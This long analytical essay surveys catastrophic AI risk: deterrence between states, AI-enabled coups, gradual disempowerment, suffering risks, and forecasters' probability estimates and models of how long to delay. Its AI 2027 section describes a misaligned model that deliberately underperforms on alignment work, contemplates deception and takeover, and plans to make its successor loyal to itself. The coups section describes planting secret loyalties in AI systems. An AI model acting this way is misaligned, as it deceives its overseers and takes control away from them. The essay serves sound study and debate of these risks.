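Such a war could begin before anyone had built a superintelligence, because governments act on what they expect. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity.

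Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's lead could also keep the peace. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. In the AI version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state does not try to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project whether they expected it to succeed or to get out of control. To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They want separate measures against terrorists, such as tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft.

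The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a software intelligence explosion would be hard to see from outside. A government would have to judge from intelligence reports how close its rival was. It could act too late and let the rival win, or act on a false alarm and possibly start a needless war.

Sabotage might also fail. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI project. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing to a well-protected site and cut the outside connections. American officials later draw up plans to physically attack Chinese data centres. But a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation.

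MAIM therefore describes a real incentive but does not reliably prevent war. Better defences might do more to prevent it. Chan and colleagues note that AI could make the world more stable if it advanced most in fields where defenders have the advantage.

### Seizure of power by a few people

A would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could weaken this check. Heads of government or of companies could openly replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. People inside an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, which would spread wherever others used those systems. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use its skill in strategy, hacking or weapons design against everyone else.

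Secret loyalties could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a company whose AI systems must obey its chief executive. The executive could order the systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him or her. The researchers think this would probably be legal. If armies later relied on those successors, the executive could control more force than any government.

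Such a regime might last much longer than past dictatorships. Dictators have fallen because generals turned against them or soldiers refused to fire on crowds, but an AI security force would do neither. Even the dictator's death might not end the regime, because the AI systems could have orders to serve a chosen heir. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable.

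Progress in alignment makes this danger worse if alignment means only that an AI does what its owner wants. Perfect obedience would prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack and keep AI systems from taking over in pursuit of their own aims. But governments would still have reasons to fear a rival's lead, companies would still have reasons to replace people, and terrorists and plotters would gain a capable assistant that never refused.

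A lot therefore depends on whom AI systems obey and which orders they refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training them to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone secretly change the aims of future systems. Military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Companies could give many groups access to the same abilities, and allow the most powerful uses only while many people are watching. However, an AI that can refuse its owner's orders might also refuse a justified correction.

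A failed coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control without a coup, a war or any AI system disobeying its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they cannot function without them. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and voting and consumer choice may also lose much of their influence.

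Most people can buy coffee because they are paid for useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of that output goes to pay for labour. If companies bought AI labour instead of human labour, much less of this money would reach people, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and limits how badly they can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue and so can give their citizens less attention. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same, and automated police and soldiers would make its citizens' protests easier to ignore.

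Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep it going without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

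Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose total output grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 60% to 3%. People would be five times as rich as before but relatively disempowered, because almost all economic activity would serve other purposes. Their disempowerment would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

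Trying to fix one of these systems can put more strain on another. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Aligning each AI system with its owner would not solve this problem. A company that required people to approve every important decision might lose customers to a faster competitor that did not. Each manager could choose sensibly, and each AI could follow its instructions, while people's overall influence kept shrinking.

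Honest and very capable AI advisers would help people see this coming, but they might not be enough to stop it, because people often fail to solve shared problems even when they understand them. A fisherman who knows that the fish are running out still loses income if he is the only one to stop fishing. The solution is usually a rule that binds everyone, and people would have to demand such a rule while governments still needed their support.

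Jedlička thinks this picture leaves out politics. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and argues that people who lose their jobs or influence would organise and fight back. He borrows an image from *War and Technology* (2016), in which Roland writes that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

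Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but the resistance could still fail. Strikes work because employers need workers, so workers would lose power with every job that AI took over. Conflict could also speed up the process, since a government that feared its own citizens would have more reason to automate its police and army.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies have built the AI, through control over how society adopts it and support for people who lose their income. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track what share of economic output, major corporate decisions, and the media people consume comes from AI, which would show whether human influence was shrinking. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping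 that decline.

### Survival, extinction and suffering after a takeover

A misaligned AI that took control might not kill everyone. It might need human labour for some years, care about people slightly, or keep some of them alive to study. Even an indifferent AI might spare people because another powerful system wanted them to live. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a Chinese AI that cares nothing for people bargains with an American AI that cares about them. The Chinese AI mainly wants resources in space, so it lets the American one do almost whatever it likes on Earth.

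The survivors' lives could be comfortable or miserable. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Permanently losing control would be an existential catastrophe even if the survivors were healthy and well fed. Turchin and Denkenberger include late technical failures of the AI among their scenarios. Such a failure might give people another chance, but by then they might have forgotten how to run the systems that kept them alive.

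Extinction is harder to bring about than a takeover because it requires killing everyone, including people in bunkers, on submarines and on remote islands. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, the AI uses biological weapons, as Sable does, but these weapons kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Some futures could be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss suffering risks, or s-risks, which are outcomes that involve far more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth. If digital minds can suffer, copying could make this possible, because running a billion copies of a suffering mind would multiply the suffering a billionfold. An AI might create digital minds because they were useful as workers or in simulations, regardless of whether they suffered.

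Suffering could also be deliberate. A dictator with lasting control might be cruel, or one AI might threaten to harm minds that another cared about, and then carry out the threat. A nearly successful attempt at alignment could be worse than a complete failure, because an AI with a distorted idea of human welfare might keep people alive in terrible conditions, while an indifferent one might kill them for their resources. Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer, so it is unclear how seriously to take the largest of these scenarios, but the danger to people and animals exists either way.

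### *AI 2027*: one beginning, two endings

In *AI 2027*, the same events lead either to extinction or to a world in which a small committee holds enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. The table's last column covers only software improvements and compares their pace with what OpenBrain would manage without AI.

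| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding and research | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 surpasses the best human programmers | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher | about 50 times |

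Even in this scenario, a shortage of compute slows progress considerably. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each at about 50 times human speed, but progress is only about 50 times as fast because the copies have to wait for experiments.

Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it wants to succeed and to advance AI, and treats OpenBrain's rules as a nuisance. OpenBrain has asked it to design the next system, Agent-5. Rather than try to escape, Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to it.

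Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. In other tests, they find that it often thinks about deception and takeover. In October 2027 a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about these findings, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

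The endings divide when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would reverse the decision.

In the race ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as planned. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and the army, and by the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to regain control. American and Chinese AI systems then design a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace but serves the AI systems instead. People enjoy great wealth and cures for most diseases until mid-2030, when the successor kills them because they are in the way of its factories.

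In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts directly. Researchers then question older copies separately, and the contradictions between their answers give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company builds a less capable replacement that reasons in plain English, so that people can see when it is plotting, and eventually develops an aligned superintelligence. People survive, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up this power.

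By the time of the vote, the committee has few good choices because OpenBrain has already put Agent-4 in charge of much of its daily work and computer security, and has kept only a small lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend either path, and they think the slowdown ending is optimistic about how easily researchers could solve alignment.

They have since described the future they would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to prevent runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on spreading power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a similar proposal for a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

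### How the scenario compares with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 fell well short of the pace the scenario predicted. By late 2026, real progress had narrowed the gap or moved ahead. In the scenario, AI makes software progress twice as fast by the end of 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress had about doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of AI, then Anthropic's software alone may have been improving about three times as fast as before. That would put Anthropic a few months ahead of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company.

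Some early doubters have also changed their minds. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* and concluded that superhuman programmers would arrive later than the scenario predicted, because of research obstacles, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had felt far-fetched but that many of its predictions now seemed very close to reality.

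OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of everyone else, but by early 2026 several real companies were close together in the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore describes a version in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind. In such a race, one company's vote to slow down would achieve much less unless the others also slowed down.

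Warning signs have also come earlier than in the scenario. There, the public first learns of serious misalignment at OpenBrain in October 2027. The real attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, though nobody found a long-term plan like Agent-4's behind it. The United States and China have already agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, while in the scenario China's proposals for arms control have still made no progress by August 2027.

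People can also still read much of what AI systems write as they reason. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives up this ability in spring 2027, when Agent-3 begins to think in streams of numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their story would be considerably more hopeful if the systems that automated AI research still reasoned in honest English. The advantage may not last, given Pachocki's warning about this method.

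The most important predictions are still untested because they concern 2027 and later. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their predictions up to the end of 2026 mainly on existing trends, and considered them much better grounded than the later ones. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described.

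## How the dangers are weighed against the benefits

Deciding how fast to build AGI means weighing these disasters against the benefits people hope for. That requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and a view about whose lives count.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", is 5%. It comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the 2,778 respondents, all of whom had presented or published work at leading AI venues, put the chance at 5% or more.

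In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, exchanged arguments before making their final forecasts. After months of discussion, the two groups were hardly any closer to agreeing about AI. Most individual estimates of the probability of extinction lay between one in a million and 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks.

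| Date | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
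| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-related catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Respondents think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

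Some people inside the field give far higher figures for extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without naming a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% over the next three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade. Averaging these figures would not be sensible because they differ in timeframe and assumptions.

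### How the question changes the answer

Small changes of wording can double an estimate. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the figure for AI in general, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause either outcome. In the same survey, the median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

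For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% prioritised existential risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers' views are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests. However, someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is already happening, such as disinformation, so the 3% figure is compatible with the median from 2023.

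Some people also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Of these, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least one respondent in five agreed with both statements.

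AI researchers' opinions about the speed of development may have shifted. In an earlier survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These results show a trend only if both surveys asked similar researchers similar questions. Opposing maximum speed is also a weaker position than wanting to slow down.

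*Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid-progress scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow-progress one. A reader objected that this summary seriously misreported the experts' answers. Any overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 depends heavily on these probabilities, because the median estimate is five times as high under rapid progress.

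### Opinion and risk

Field's respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, while the other expected advanced AI to behave as an agent with a drive to preserve itself. Those in the first cluster wanted AGI sooner, knew less about alignment research, and tended to think that people could always switch AI off. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is one of the main premises of MIRI's argument.

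People who already worry about AI have more reason to read the arguments, so Field's survey doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The survey is still useful because it suggests that many people base their estimates of catastrophe on a general picture of what AI is, and that few base them on working through the arguments.

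Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar criticism of the 2023 survey. He declined to take part, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. He told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Roughly six in seven of the 20,000 or so researchers invited did not answer. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether researchers consider the danger real, and that at least one survey should ask them.

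The risk from superintelligence can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases to count. A median estimate of 5% means only that half the respondents chose a number at least that high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast of scores on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three quarters of those forecasters also saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Predicting test scores a year ahead is a very different task, so success at it does little to confirm their forecast of such outcomes.

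Breaking the risk into premises, as Carlsmith did, at least lets readers see which step they reject. If the people deciding how fast to develop AI go ahead without estimating the risk, they are still acting as if it were small enough to accept. The surveys give good reason to take a risk of several percent seriously, but they cannot show whether the true figure is closer to 1% or 30%.

### What a year's delay would cost

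A simple example shows how a probability can lead to a decision. Suppose that AGI would end all deaths if it went well, and kill everyone if it went badly. About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive, so a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If people use that year to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, they save 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million lives on average, and the delay is worth it. If they lower it by only half a point, they save 40 million, and it is not. The break-even point is

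60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

This example depends on several assumptions:

- AGI would prevent every death. If it prevented only half of them, the threshold would fall to about 0.38 points.
- Everyone who dies during the delay would have survived without it. Some would have died in the catastrophe instead. If the risk starts at 20%, this lowers the threshold to about 0.6 points.
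- The delay adds no danger of its own, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.
- Each death counts equally. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, so counting lost years of normal life would favour delay. If AGI could keep everyone alive for centuries, their ages would matter much less.
- Only people now alive count.

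The next table assumes that each year of safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, that 0.75% of people die each year, and that developers keep waiting as long as another year of delay would save more lives than would be lost by waiting.

| Risk of extinction at the start | Best delay if research removes 20% of the risk each year | Best delay if it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none |
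| 5% | 2 years | none |
| 20% | 8 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 12 years | 19 years |

People who agree about the value of every life can still recommend opposite policies, because on these assumptions someone who accepts the 2% estimate would launch at once, while someone who accepts 20% would wait for most of a decade. If research is slower, waiting is pointless when the risk is small, but a large risk calls for a longer wait because it takes longer to reduce.

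### When future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. At today's birth rate, about 100 billion people would be born over the next 800 years. If they count as much as the living, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives, while a year's delay would still mean the loss of about 60 million. The threshold then falls from 0.75 to about 0.06 percentage points. A longer future or a larger population would lower it further.

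Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), beginning with what looks like an argument for speed. Stars are burning energy that could support people. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could sustain at least 10^23 human lives at a time, and that each second of delay in settling it loses, conservatively, more than 10^14 potential lives. If the minds ran on computers, the loss would be 10^29 lives per second.

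But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of their potential value, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, should accept a delay of more than ten million years in return for cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

This conclusion follows only if creating additional happy people is as valuable as helping existing ones. Many philosophers reject that assumption. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist miss nothing. Bostrom noted even then that someone who cares only about existing people has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety, since those people will die if the technology comes too late.

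A person can give future people some weight without accepting Bostrom's figures. Many parents would care about the deaths of grandchildren not yet born, and a project begun centuries ago can lose much of its point if nobody is left to continue it. Either concern would lower the threshold, though neither is enough to set it precisely.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the dangers and benefits for people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now living will die of ageing or disease.

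His simplest model compares life expectancies. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, accidents and other remaining causes of death would still limit life to an average of about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable, because the model leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years become less valuable. If a life's value rose only with the square root of its length, for example, the limit would fall to 83%.

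The simple model also assumes that people must choose between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety improves with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually not for long. For many of the model's settings, he recommends moving quickly to systems with AGI's capabilities and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he thinks safety work is likely to be most productive when researchers can study the actual system. Giving priority to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

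Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object more to what its calculation omits than to the arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström describes the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's forum version says the calculation assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem, and expects people to use it as a general case for acceleration. The commenter adds that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand.

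Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and examined it separately because it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. He had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves this for future work. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that nobody should choose a policy based on its results alone.

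His preferred timing also has a practical weakness. A brief pause just before deployment requires companies to stop when their systems are most valuable and competitors are close behind. If AI is already doing most of the research, a company might also pass the right stopping point within weeks. Advancing quickly and then pausing is therefore a good plan only if somebody can be relied on to enforce the pause.

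### What extra wealth and longer life are worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses economics to ask how much risk greater wealth could justify. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time, keeping their gains and facing no further risk. He values a year of life today at six times what a person consumes in that year.

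The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the three formulas below, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and each formula gives a value of 6 today.

| Value of a year of life | Highest possible value | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | no limit | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
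| 7 − 1/*c* | 7 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With the logarithm in the first row, each year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to the value of life, however rich people already are. A 1% annual chance of losing everything means an expected loss of 1% of that value each year. This loss equals the gain when the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

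In the other rows, even unlimited wealth could raise the value of life only from 6 to 7 or 6.5. Someone who already lives comfortably has little to gain from becoming a thousand times richer and a great deal to lose by dying. The choice of how to value money therefore changes the acceptable risk from one in three to one in fifty.

Longer life justifies taking much more risk than greater wealth does. Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI halves the death rate if it goes well, and finds that people should then accept a risk of roughly 25% to 30%, even if extra consumption quickly loses its value. To see roughly why, suppose that death and the lower weight given to later years together reduce the value of the future by 2% a year, and that halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%. The future's total value then rises by a third, so a 25% risk of losing it all would cancel the gain.

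The example may be too favorable to AI in some ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10% or more a year in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. Jones also assumes the risk is the same every year, which lets people collect several years of gains and then stop. If most of the danger came from the first superintelligence, they might have to accept nearly all of the risk before they received most of the benefits. And his model has a single planner who weighs everyone's interests, but in reality a few companies and governments decide.

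### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the question of consent, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of the development of superintelligence.

Young and old people have different interests in delaying AGI, which a total of lives saved does not show. In a rich country, about 0.1% of 20-year-olds die each year, compared with about 5% of 80-year-olds. If people cared only about their own survival, and safe AGI would end all deaths, a 20-year-old should want a year's delay whenever it cut the risk of AGI killing them by more than 0.1 percentage points, while an 80-year-old should want it only if it cut that risk by more than 5 points.

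Requiring everyone's agreement would not solve the problem, because some people would refuse any risk of extinction, while someone with a fatal illness might refuse any delay. Governments already impose smaller risks without unanimous consent, for example when they license power stations. They usually do so under laws that citizens can change, and they can compensate the people harmed or reverse a bad decision. None of this is possible after extinction, which is a strong reason to require more public agreement for AGI than for an ordinary technology.

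The public has not given that agreement. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted to keep it under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These polls show a wish for caution, but they do not measure how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer, and they cover only the United States, while the danger is worldwide.

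The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security professionals between April and July, according to its *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). It asked them how likely an AI-induced catastrophe was, and above what likelihood they would no longer push to maintain American leadership in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that for 61% of them, their estimate of the risk had already reached or passed their own limit. The survey closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

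AI companies have begun to consult outsiders but still make the decisions themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models in September and gave the public six weeks to comment. Such comments can improve the code, but they don't give the public the power to stop a training run. The paper also stresses that some of the starkest warnings that month came from people developing AI. Citizens can hardly give informed consent if only employees know how strong the evidence for these warnings is.

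The people who decide whether to launch an AGI may also have reasons to accept more risk than others would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger. Suppose a company accepts risks of up to 10% and is holding back a system that it thinks has a 16% chance of causing extinction. A technique that halves the risk to 8% would lead the company to launch, exposing everyone else to a risk they didn't face while the system was held back.

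### What waiting can teach

Even someone who expects AGI to be worth the risk may do better to wait, because a delay can end at any time while extinction is permanent. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with a 1% risk of extinction, or hard, with a 41% risk. Launching now would then carry a 21% risk. But if one year of research would show whether alignment is easy or hard, developers could wait for the result, then launch if it is easy or spend another twenty years lowering the risk to 1% if it is hard.

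During the first year of waiting, 0.75% of the people now alive die. In the hard case, about another 14% die over the following twenty years. Including the 1% risk that remains in both cases, the average loss is about 9% of people now alive, compared with 21% from launching immediately. Most of this advantage comes from learning whether the long delay is necessary before having to choose it.

The example assumes that people learn something useful and then act on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains why a slower pace alone may achieve little. Part of the danger comes from each step to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. That part depends on how far developers go, not how long they take, so slower development spreads the same danger over more months. Slowing down helps if safety research makes each step less dangerous in the meantime.

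*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures danger as a hazard, the chance each month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, a risk of about 11%. A 75% risk over a whole takeoff, used in an example from the AI Futures Project, corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Halving that total reduces the probability only to 50%, and halving it again reduces it to 29%. If the danger starts very high, modest progress in safety leaves most of it in place.

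The balance of dangers and benefits also depends on who waits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer and a follower, and compares the chance of catastrophe if they race with the chance if one or both pause.

| Policy | If a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months | If it lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
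| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

A leader acting alone can pause for only about a year before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer, but the follower still gets closer. After 24 months of it, the follower could catch up in less than six months instead of twelve, so the leader might be tempted to break the agreement.

The percentages depend on assumptions about how fast knowledge spreads and what safety research achieves. But for people who care only about the living, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. In the 18-month case, the joint pause lowers the risk by 73 points, so it would still be worthwhile if the model overstated the benefit fortyfold. Sceptics who put the whole risk below 1% would reject the pause, because there would be too little risk to remove.

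Models of this kind are easy to get wrong. The post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added pauses to Jones's analysis, but an error in its code could make the program return a pause length that was not the best. With corrected code, published in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

At present, nobody could reliably carry out a joint pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of the leading companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools for one. Those tools would take time to build, and an intelligence explosion might leave no time to build them. Developing them now would not commit anyone to a pause, so even people who expect to oppose one could support having the option.
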